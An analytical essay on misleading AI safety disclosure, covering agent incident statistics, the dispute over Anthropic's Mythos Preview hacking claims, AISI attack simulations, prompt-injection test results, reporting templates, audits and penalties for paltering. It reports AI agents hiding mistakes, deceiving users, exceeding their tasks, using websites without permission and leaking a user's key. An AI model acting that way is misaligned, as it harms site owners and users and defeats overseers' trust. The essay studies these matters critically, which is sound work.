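Examples show what kinds of misbehaviour are possible, and a count shows how often the developer has recorded them. Suppose a developer reviews 10 million sessions and finds 30,000 incidents. In 29,000 of them an agent saved a file in the wrong place, in 990 it hid a mistake, and in ten it broke into another company's systems. If the developer publishes two examples of each kind, readers may think that a third of the incidents were break-ins, when the true share is one in 3,000. If a newspaper publishes only the total, readers may think all 30,000 were break-ins.

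The total is also a poor guide to whether the models are getting worse, because it rises and falls with how hard the developer looks for incidents. If the developer reviews twice as many sessions the next year, and its monitor catches twice the share of incidents, it will record 120,000 even if the models' behaviour hasn't changed.

OpenAI published its reasons for choosing examples, which helps readers judge them. It says it looks for cases that provide useful evidence, such as new ways of evading oversight, failures of a safeguard, and behaviour that contradicts a published safety assessment. The last of these is an unusually demanding promise, because OpenAI would have to publicise evidence against its own system cards. But a preference for new behaviour could leave out common behaviour, such as agents filling people's websites with messages. Repeated cases teach researchers very little,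 although they may annoy website owners as much as the first case did.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each incident for how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task and how much it tried to deceive people. It counts 25 cases that involved some of both, and five in which the agent's deception could have fooled a user who looked more closely. Readers learn more about severity from these scores than from a total alone. The counts don't show how often such incidents happen, because METR can only include the ones it hears about.

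OpenAI also disclosed in late September that its agents had interacted in unanticipated ways with several US government websites, including two run by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI didn't consider any of this a breach. That may well be accurate if the agents used only public pages and data. Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026) found that agents had used more than ten other websites without permission in ways that "did not amount to hacking".

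An agent's behaviour can harm people even without a breach. Fortune (2026) describes how agents requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University tens of thousands of times. In doing so, they wrote one user's access key into a log that anybody could read.

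## Warnings of danger that critics call advertising

A developer can also mislead people by making its model sound too dangerous. A warning that a new model can break into almost any computer suggests to customers that the model is very good at programming, and to investors that its maker is ahead of competitors. Every sentence in the warning may be true, but the developer is paltering if it uses the warning to make people believe that no other model is nearly as capable when it knows that several are.

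Critics made a version of this charge in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and kept it from the general public.

### What Anthropic claimed and withheld

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, claimed that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and web browser. It warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security if such abilities spread to careless or hostile users. Anthropic gave access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that look after important software. It offered them up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay.

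*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post published the same day (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), described a few of the flaws. For 27 years, one had let attackers crash computers running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. But developers had patched fewer than 1% of the flaws, so Anthropic withheld the details of the rest, including its attacks on browsers. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify".

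As a partial remedy, they published a hash of each secret document they mentioned. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and it is practically impossible to write a different document later that produces the same code. Once Anthropic releases a document, anyone can use its hash to confirm that the company already had it in April. Until then, the hash proves very little because, as Carlini and colleagues point out, the files could be empty.

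In the post's most striking comparison, Mythos Preview turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a computer. Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6 had managed two in several hundred attempts. According to a footnote, the test left out Firefox's sandbox, the barrier that stops a malicious web page from reaching the rest of the computer.

The AI critic Gary Marcus made this his first objection in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*. He contrasted the easier test with a New York Times columnist's worry that children might accidentally blow up the power grid. Someone who saw only the figure of 181 could easily think the model had broken into a normal copy of Firefox 181 times. Carlini and colleagues also reported an exploit that escaped a browser's sandbox, but they withheld its details.

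### How many flaws people had checked

When Anthropic claimed thousands of serious flaws, people had checked 198 reports. The company later published much more.

| | 7 April | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws claimed | "Thousands" rated high or critical | 6,202 rated high or critical | 37,966 of any severity |
| Reports people had checked | 198 | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| What they found | 89% matched the model's severity rating exactly | 90.6% were real and 62.4% were high or critical | 94.2% were real |
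| Patched | Under 1% of all flaws found | 75 of 530 reported | 629 of 5,087 reported |

The May figures come from a follow-up post, also called *Project Glasswing*, in which Anthropic counted only flaws in open-source software. Anthropic's partners said they had found more than ten thousand other flaws in their own products. The November figures come from a dashboard that combines findings from all Claude models (Anthropic, 2026), so they don't show what Mythos Preview found on its own.

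The small sample in April seems to have overstated the model's accuracy. Carlini and colleagues reported that the experts nearly always agreed with the model's severity ratings, but by May, checkers had confirmed only 62.4% of the flaws it rated high or critical. Software maintainers may be stricter still. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities.

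Even so, two rough estimates support the word "thousands". At the rate in the May post, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 claimed flaws would be serious. Garrity's figures imply that maintainers call about 56 flaws serious for every 100 that Claude does. If 90.6% of the 6,202 are real and that ratio applies to them, about 3,150 are serious. Both estimates assume that the unchecked findings resemble the checked ones, and neither shows how many flaws Anthropic had found by 7 April.

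Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the findings counted as "real" in the rate also include duplicates and flaws that the maintainers don't intend to fix. Garrity retells the experience of the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. They received five findings from Mythos: three false alarms, one ordinary bug and one vulnerability.

Garrity doubts the rate partly because Anthropic's public ledger then listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. This is weak evidence because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the details and creates a new hash. His complaint about the bookkeeping is stronger. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while the ledger listed 202, and in November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, mainly because it had counted many findings twice.

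In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) found it "weird" that so few of the flaws had patches, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had explained in May that it was early in the usual 90-day period for fixing flaws, and that some overworked maintainers had asked it to slow down. The explanation about timing has weakened since then, but the one about maintainers still holds because most open-source maintainers are volunteers. A slow patch is therefore weak evidence of whether a flaw was serious.

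### What cheaper models could find

Schneier also says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models, but he gives no figures. Flyingpenguin's *Executive Summary for Claude Mythos Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that two of Anthropic's cheaper models produced eight findings in two minutes for $0.75, and that two of the findings matched flaws Anthropic had showcased. It also reports that the company Calif.io used Opus 4.6 to reproduce one of the showcased exploits in about four hours.

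These comparisons share a problem that Carlini and colleagues noted in their own results. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but they warned that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody knew which of a thousand runs would succeed. All the runs together cost just under $20,000. Someone reproducing a published flaw knows that it exists and roughly where to look, so $0.75 may be the price of finding a flaw only after someone else has narrowed the search.

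Anthropic had also conceded part of the critics' case on the first day. Carlini and colleagues wrote that Opus 4.6, which was already on sale, had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, say that Anthropic was most worried by the new model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Finding the same flaws with a cheap model doesn't test this claim. Calif.io's result is relevant to it, because Carlini and colleagues had put Opus 4.6's success rate at building exploits by itself near zero. But one success with a known flaw doesn't show how often Opus 4.6 would succeed with unknown ones.

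The launch announcement put less emphasis on this distinction. It claimed that AI could now beat nearly all humans at "finding and exploiting" flaws, and its headline number was a count of discoveries. An ordinary reader could easily conclude that discovery on this scale needed Mythos Preview. Anthropic's technical posts show that it had a narrower, better argument.

### A model near the existing trend

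Marcus also argues that Mythos Preview was no breakthrough. *Misplaced panic over AI progress* cites a graph by the writer Ramez Naam on which the model is "not actually far off trend". The graph uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of what models can do. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport reaches a similar conclusion from a cybersecurity benchmark on which Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which he calls solid incremental progress.

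The same scores also mean that the share of tasks the model failed fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows whether the newly solved tasks are the ones that matter to an attacker. The broad index has a different limitation, because a model that is average overall for its date can still be unusually good at hacking.

A model that is near the trend can also be dangerous, because steady improvement can carry models past the point where they can do serious harm. Marcus's evidence counts against the claim that Anthropic had leapt far ahead of everyone's expectations, but models could still have become good enough at hacking to worry about. He himself called the demonstration a reason to get "our regulatory and technical house in order".

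### The 32-step attack

The best early check came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had access to the model and wasn't selling it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

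Luck could explain some of the difference between three successes and none, since a model that usually fails might have succeeded with more attempts. The averages are more informative because they use every step of every attempt, and they show a clear improvement over a model that Anthropic had already released.

AISI's result supports the claim that Mythos Preview could carry out a long attack on a small, poorly defended network once it was given access and told to attack. The simulation had no human defenders, and the model wasn't penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI said it couldn't be sure the model would succeed against a well-defended system. The test also wasn't designed to check how many flaws Anthropic had found in real software, or whether releasing the model would have caused the severe harm Anthropic described.

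A second simulation was closer to the columnist's fear about the power grid because it included systems like those that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network and never finished. In May, AISI tested a newer version, which finished the industrial simulation in 3 of 10 attempts and the first simulation in 6 of 10. Within weeks, the April failure was no longer a good reason to feel reassured.

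### Who profits from a warning

Marcus's more serious accusation in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* is about motive. He says that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the announcement and that the company began selling a Mythos model two months later with some guardrails added. He calls this routine "Scare, hype, release" and traces it to 2019, when OpenAI said its GPT-2 model was too dangerous to release in full. Several people who worked on that announcement, including Dario Amodei, later moved to Anthropic.

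Anthropic's plans for a share sale add to the suspicion. Tom's Hardware describes Anthropic and OpenAI as seeking money from the public while cheaper Chinese models erode their lead. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing of their calls to slow down AI development "very suspicious". But she thinks the companies have real safety concerns as well as commercial ones, and Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute also believes many of their fears are genuine.

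A commercial motive makes a warning less informative but doesn't make it false. Suppose a reader thinks a new model has a 50% chance of being dangerous. If its developer would announce a real danger 90% of the time and an imaginary one 60% of the time, because warnings bring in customers, then the warning should raise the reader's estimate to 60% (0.45 ÷ 0.75). If the developer gained nothing from warnings and announced an imaginary danger only 10% of the time, the estimate should rise to 90%. The warning would be evidence of safety only if the developer were more likely to give it when the model was harmless.

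A company's conflicts of interest matter more when it proposes rules than when it only describes a danger. Von Thun fears a "safety cartel", in which the largest developers decide what counts as an acceptable risk and who may compete. Even if the danger is real, a rule that mostly hurts the company's rivals could be a bad response to it.

Anthropic turned away paying customers by restricting the model, which is some evidence that its warnings were sincere. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company loses little by withholding a product that it isn't ready to sell or lacks the computing power to run, and outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic gave up.

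The later release doesn't prove that the warning was a trick either. Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to sell models of this class once it had better safeguards. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the version it released for general use, Claude Fable 5, places unusual limits on what users can do. But the speed of the release is awkward for Anthropic. On 22 May, it said that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse, and it released Fable 5 within weeks. Anthropic may have finished the work quickly, or exaggerated how much was left. In October, when it expanded a programme for security professionals, it was still checking who could use its models' advanced hacking abilities. That fits a continuing concern better than a publicity stunt that was already over.

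"We were played", as Marcus put it in April, is a claim about what Anthropic intended, and none of this evidence settles it.

### What would separate an accurate warning from an inflated one

The most useful missing evidence is a fair comparison of Mythos Preview with several cheaper models. Testers could give each model the same unfamiliar software and budget, and have people check every report without knowing which model wrote it. They would also need to count false alarms. Suppose two models each find 40 of 50 hidden flaws, but one also raises 60 false alarms and the other 6,000. If each report takes half an hour to check, the first model's reports take 50 hours and the second's 3,020. A critic could truthfully say that both models found 40 flaws, though only the first would be much use to a small security team.

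The testers would also need to check whether each model could turn the flaws into working attacks on systems with their normal defences on. If Mythos Preview did no better at this than a cheap model, Anthropic's main argument for restricting it would fail. AISI said in April that it planned to build simulations with active monitoring and defenders. Since then, later Claude models and OpenAI's agents have broken into real organisations' systems during tests. These break-ins make the general danger harder to dismiss, but they don't show what Mythos Preview could have done in April.

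In April, Anthropic forecast that such abilities would soon spread beyond its own model. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished AISI's 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts, matching Mythos Preview's first result. This partial confirmation supports Anthropic's warning for a hospital deciding whether to strengthen its network. It should also have disappointed any investor who had read the warning as proof of a long lead over OpenAI.

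## What makes misleading disclosure harder

A customer who suspects that a safety report omits something can ask the developer about it directly. Schweitzer and Croson (1999), in *Curtailing Deception*, tested direct questions in two negotiation studies. In the first, with 80 participants, direct questions reduced deception. In the second, with 74 pairs of negotiators, direct questions were particularly good at preventing lies of omission but may have increased lies of commission.

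A direct question takes away the option of saying nothing, so some people who would have kept quiet will admit the problem, and others will lie about it. A customer who hears a lie is worse off than one who hears nothing, but a lie is easier to prove later than an omission, especially if the lie is in writing.

People can also palter when asked a direct question, as the land buyers did in Rogers and colleagues' experiments, so the wording of the question matters. According to the Program on Negotiation's *Learn How to Detect Lies in Negotiation*, Schweitzer and Croson predicted that specific questions would get more honest answers than general ones. They also expected "What is the return rate on your products?" to work better than a question that assumes the rate is low.

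In *Eliciting the Truth, the Whole Truth, and Nothing but the Truth* (2018), Minson, VanEpps and colleagues compared questions that presume a problem, questions that presume there isn't one, and general questions that don't mention problems. The Saturday Evening Post's *How to Get an Honest Answer* (2018) gives an example of the second kind: "You don't use social media during work, right?" An interviewer could instead presume a problem by asking how much time the candidate spends on social media at work.

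In face-to-face job recruitment meetings, people disclosed more undesirable information when a question presumed a problem than when it did not. Another study suggested that this wording works because it makes the questioner seem assertive and knowledgeable. Minson told The Saturday Evening Post that such a question signals "you're knowledgeable about an area and you're not easily fooled".

### Three questions for a developer

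Suppose a hospital is considering buying the AI assistant that ignored malicious instructions in email text but obeyed 100 of the 500 hidden in attachments. The table pairs each of three questions that presume a problem with a softer version.

| Soft question | Question that presumes a problem | A true answer that still dodges it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the assistant secure? | In your worst test, how often did it obey hidden instructions? | "Far less often than our previous model." |
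| Did you test the product we'd be buying? | How did the version and settings you tested differ from what we'd get? | "The differences were minor." |
| Is there anything else we should know? | Which test results did you leave out of your report, and why? | "We publish everything our safety framework requires." |

The answer to the first question should be a number, so the hospital can easily tell that the reply in the last column doesn't answer it. The second question would have helped people who saw the chatbot ratings of a Llama 4 version they couldn't download. The third helps when a company has read its own promises narrowly, because the customer asks about the results instead of the rules.

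The hospital should put its questions in writing, partly so its staff can check each answer against the question. It should also ask for answers from someone who ran the tests, because a salesperson who has never seen the attachment results can't disclose them, however assertively the hospital asks.

Assertive questions can annoy people. The Notre Dame Center for Ethical Leadership's *you can promote honesty by asking better questions* says this happened mainly when Minson and colleagues' interviewers asked about rare behaviour, such as playing online games at work. Every model fails some tests, so asking about the worst result shouldn't offend anyone, but asking what the developer left out is closer to an accusation.

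The technique might also become less effective if everyone used it. If people answer honestly because the questioner seems well informed, developers may become less candid once they realise that every customer is copying the same three questions from a list. The questions would still make omissions harder.

### A template for biological and chemical tests

Few readers of a launch post get to question anyone. With a reporting template, experts decide what to ask, and every developer can answer in public. STREAM is a template for reporting how a model did on question-and-answer tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Its first version has 28 criteria in six groups:

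- **Threat:** what danger the test relates to, what score would be worrying, and an example question.
- **Construction:** how many questions there are, and who or what marks the answers.
- **Elicitation:** which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how hard it tried to get good answers.
- **Performance:** the scores, the number of runs and the margin of error.
- **Baseline:** how human experts did on the same test, or another useful comparison.
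- **Interpretation:** what the developer concluded, and what evidence would have changed its mind.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied these criteria to three reports from spring 2025. They chose reports that were among the most detailed. The table gives some of the scores. The totals differ because some criteria don't apply to every test.

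| Report | Test | Criteria at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long-form questions about biological risks | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Its best-documented test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-documented tests | 5 of 19 |

For 16 of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, at least one report complied fully or in part, so each company could improve by copying the others. No report met any of the other seven. For instance, none included an example question or a description of the evidence that would have changed its conclusions.

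Two of their examples show how a missing detail can change what readers conclude. On a virology test, o3 and OpenAI's older o1 both scored 59%, which suggests that o3 was no better. OpenAI had used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's creators made both models pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, and the creators hadn't yet published their recommended method. But a reader who didn't know that one version was easier would have missed o3's improvement.

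Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. (On the virology test, the experts had answered the harder version.) A graph of steady progress within one family of models looks much more worrying once it includes the experts' scores.

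These scores are old, and OpenAI's card for Astra has since included numerical thresholds and comparisons with experts for its biology tests. The scores also involve judgement. Two people independently assessed most of the tests, settled disagreements with a third person, and invited the companies' safety teams to object, but Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people could score some items differently.

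STREAM also has a sensible rule for details that a developer says are too dangerous to publish. The developer can still get credit by showing them to a third party who publicly vouches for them.

### Audit cards and Evaluation Cards

A reader also needs to know who ran a test and on what terms. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a template for reporting this. Testers should state who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed their work. They should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the test's limitations.

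Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account. The reports averaged 1.25 for describing what was tested, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the selection and payment of testers. Only three reports had any information on selection, conflicts of interest or contracts, and it was mostly about the people who supplied the human baseline. None listed changes, such as further training of the model, that would make its findings out of date.

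Templates like these depend on somebody filling them in. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) instead uses software to collect published results and show what is missing. It covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. The software checks whether a result includes some basic settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether different reports agree.

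Of the combinations of model, test and measure examined, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting. Where developers and outsiders both reported results for the same model on the same test, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outsiders gave 17% on average. Some of this gap might come from how the results were collected, because a public leaderboard can omit settings that a developer published elsewhere.

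For 98.2% of model-test pairings, only one party had reported a score, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations had published the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Reuel and colleagues don't allow for chance variation, so some of those differences may mean little. More encouragingly, the developer was the only source for less than 1% of results on safety tests, compared with 15% on tests of models acting as agents.

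The cards have a version for non-specialists that describes gaps in plain language, such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented," but they don't give grades. The plain wording should help readers who overlook gaps, but it will do less for those who notice a gap and underestimate its significance, as many players did in Jin and colleagues' game.

### How a completed template can mislead

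Suppose a developer runs five tests of its model's knowledge of how to make biological weapons. The model scores higher than human experts on three and lower on two. The developer reports only the two tests with the lower scores, including example questions, error margins, expert scores and every other detail that STREAM requires. Both tests could get full marks because the criteria apply only to tests in the report. A reader who sees the perfect marks will probably trust this report more than an untidy one that includes all five tests.

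A high disclosure score doesn't mean that the tests were good. Under Staufer and colleagues' scoring, a report gets the full 2 points for review if it states that nobody reviewed it and explains why. That is reasonable for a measure of openness, but a company could quote the score as if it measured safety. Reuel and colleagues similarly warn that their completeness score measures "adequacy not rigor".

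A developer can also fill a disclosure field with a true but useless statement. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face. Of these, 498 had a model card and 376 had sections on safety. But those sections often relied on disclaimers, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", without describing how anyone had tested the model or when it had failed. The most popular models were no better documented than the others.

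Including fields for safety tests in a reporting template makes missing information easier to see, but an entry of "N.A." can still be ambiguous. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025) proposes one such template and includes sample cards filled in from what developers had published. The card for one of Alibaba's Qwen models has "N.A." in every field for safety tests and outside risk assessments. Readers can't tell whether this means that nobody ran a test, that nobody published the result, or that the question doesn't apply. Developers should have to state which of these is the case.

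Developers can partly address selective reporting by publishing a list of the tests they plan to run before they run them. If the list has five tests and the report has two, anyone can ask about the other three. Hardly anybody does this yet, and Reuel and colleagues found no links to such plans among the 635 benchmarks they studied. A dishonest developer could still run all five tests in private first and then list only the two it liked, so someone also needs to see its internal records.

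### Outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. It recommends letting auditors interview staff and examine the insides of models, training processes, records of how companies use their computing power, and internal decisions. An auditor with this access could find the three missing biology tests even if nobody had listed them in advance.

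They describe four levels of assurance. The first is the best that outside auditors currently do, and they recommend it for all developers of advanced AI. At the second, which they want the leading companies to reach soon, auditors see more confidential information, rely less on what the company tells them, and look at the company as a whole. The third and fourth aren't yet technically and organisationally feasible. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out serious deception by the company, so a clean audit today doesn't prove that a developer is hiding nothing.

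The choice of auditor matters too. Suppose each auditor independently has a 20% chance of missing a particular flaw. If a developer can quietly try three auditors and publish only the most favourable report, it has a 49% chance of getting one that misses the flaw (1 − 0.8³). Brundage and colleagues want standard terms that prevent this. They also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They say it is urgent to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of the proposal's contributors work for METR and Apollo Research, which already test models for developers, so they have a stake in the idea as well as first-hand knowledge of its difficulties.

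Under the proposal, the company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. Its board and executives, and sometimes regulators, would receive the full report, while the public might get only a summary or redacted version. That protects real secrets, but it also gives the company another opportunity to palter. An auditor's summary could read "we found no serious problems in the systems we examined" and leave out the full report's explanation that the company had kept the riskiest system out of the audit. The public version therefore needs to state what the auditors couldn't examine and who decided that.

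An audit can also go out of date. A developer might truthfully advertise that an auditor approved its safeguards, even though it has since changed the model. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true.

The news agency ANI reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had committed itself to having "embedded" outside evaluators and that OpenAI's Sam Altman had pledged to match this. An evaluator who works inside a company for months has a much better chance of noticing an unreported test than one who visits for a week. But a company could truthfully say that it has embedded evaluators whatever they are allowed to see or publish. How much the public gains depends on questions such as:

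1. Can evaluators look through test records themselves, or only ask for particular results?
2. Does their access include models that the company uses only internally?
3. Can they publish a conclusion that the company dislikes, and who settles a dispute about redactions?
4. Can the company end the arrangement without giving a public reason?

METR and the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could at least disclose the limits OpenAI had set on their work, but a stricter contract may prevent other evaluators from doing so.

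### Separate penalties for lying and misleading

Questions, templates and audits all work better if a company loses something by misleading people. California's SB 53, for example, bans misleading statements about compliance as well as false ones. Bertomeu and Cheynel analyze a mathematical model in which a sender faces one penalty for departing from the literal truth and another for causing false beliefs.

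In the model, language is imperfect. A developer knows its product's true quality, *q*, but the literally accurate report, *t*, also includes some random noise. A test might happen to contain the questions a model is good at, so that an accurate report of the score makes the model look better than it is. The developer sends a report *r*, and readers form a belief *p* about quality. The developer's payoff is:

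*p* − (*c*/2)(*r* − *t*)² − (*e*/2)(*p* − *q*)²

The first term is the developer's benefit from readers thinking well of the product. The second is the cost of lying, which depends on how far the report *r* is from the literal truth *t*. The third is the cost of deception, which depends on how far readers' belief *p* is from what the developer knows. A palter, in which *r* equals *t* but *p* is too high, carries a cost of deception but no cost of lying.

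Suppose true quality and the noise both average zero with a variance of 1, and the lying cost *c* is 1. Let *b* be how much readers' belief rises when the report rises by one point. The developer exaggerates until the benefit of a little more exaggeration equals its cost:

*b* = (*r* − *t*) + *eb*(*p* − *q*)

Readers know the penalties and expect exaggeration, so their beliefs are right on average and the last term averages zero. The average exaggeration therefore equals *b*. If readers respond rationally to such reports, then *eb*² + (2 − *e*)*b* − 1 = 0, which determines *b* for any deception cost.

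The table gives the results for three deception costs. The fourth column is for a product of average quality (*q* = 0) with a flattering test, so the literally accurate report is 1.

| Deception cost | Average exaggeration | Share of the variance in quality revealed | What readers believe when the truth is 0 and the accurate report is 1 | Developer's average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.13 |
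| 1 | 0.62 | 72% | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 95% | 0.22 | 0.71 |

With no penalty for deception, the developer always reports the literal truth plus 0.5. Readers subtract the 0.5, but they can't tell how much of the remainder comes from quality and how much from a flattering test. A heavier penalty for lying would reduce the exaggeration, but the report would still reveal only 50% of the variance, because the developer would pass on all the noise.

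A deception cost gives the developer a reason to correct for the noise. When that cost is 4, the developer passes on only about 28% of the noise. Readers then have better reason to trust the report, so *b* rises, and each point of exaggeration raises their opinion of the product more. Developers therefore exaggerate more, even though readers end up better informed.

The two penalties can work against each other. If the deception penalty stays at 4 and the lying penalty also rises to 4, average exaggeration falls from 0.81 to 0.15, but the share revealed drops from 95% to 72%. The developer sticks more closely to the literal truth, even when it is misleading. Bertomeu and Cheynel conclude that the most efficient way to get nearly full information is to penalize deception very heavily and tolerate some literal untruth. They don't recommend abolishing the lying penalty, because readers would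 then learn nothing from the report in the kind of equilibrium they study.

In theory, an extra penalty for statements that are both untrue and misleading could bring about nearly full disclosure at almost no cost to the sender. But this design still needs a heavy separate penalty for deception. A regulator who punished only statements that were both untrue and misleading would leave paltering unpunished, because paltering misleads with true statements.

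### Why a regulator can't simply copy the model

A court can apply the lying penalty by comparing the words with the facts. But to apply the deception penalty exactly, a regulator would need to know what the developer privately believed and what its readers came to believe. In practice, the regulator would have to estimate both, and might penalize an honest developer by mistake. For Bertomeu and Cheynel, the cost can be a fine, but it could also come from a customer who stops buying or from a seller's remaining stake in the product.

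The readers in the model are also much more sophisticated than most people, because they know how much exaggeration to expect and subtract exactly that much. Someone who took every report literally would overestimate the average product by 0.5 with no deception cost and by 0.81 with a deception cost of 4, so a policy that helps sophisticated readers could harm naive ones. The experiments on silence and needless complexity suggest that many real readers fall between the two.

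A system card contains hundreds of claims, but the developer in the model always knows and reports a single number. It can't skip a test, leave out a result or publish nothing. Its average penalty rises from 0.13 to 0.71 as the deception cost goes from 0 to 4, which would give a real developer a strong reason to disclose less. If a regulator raised the penalty for misleading reports without also requiring developers to run and report particular tests, the number of misleading reports might fall mainly because developers published fewer reports overall.
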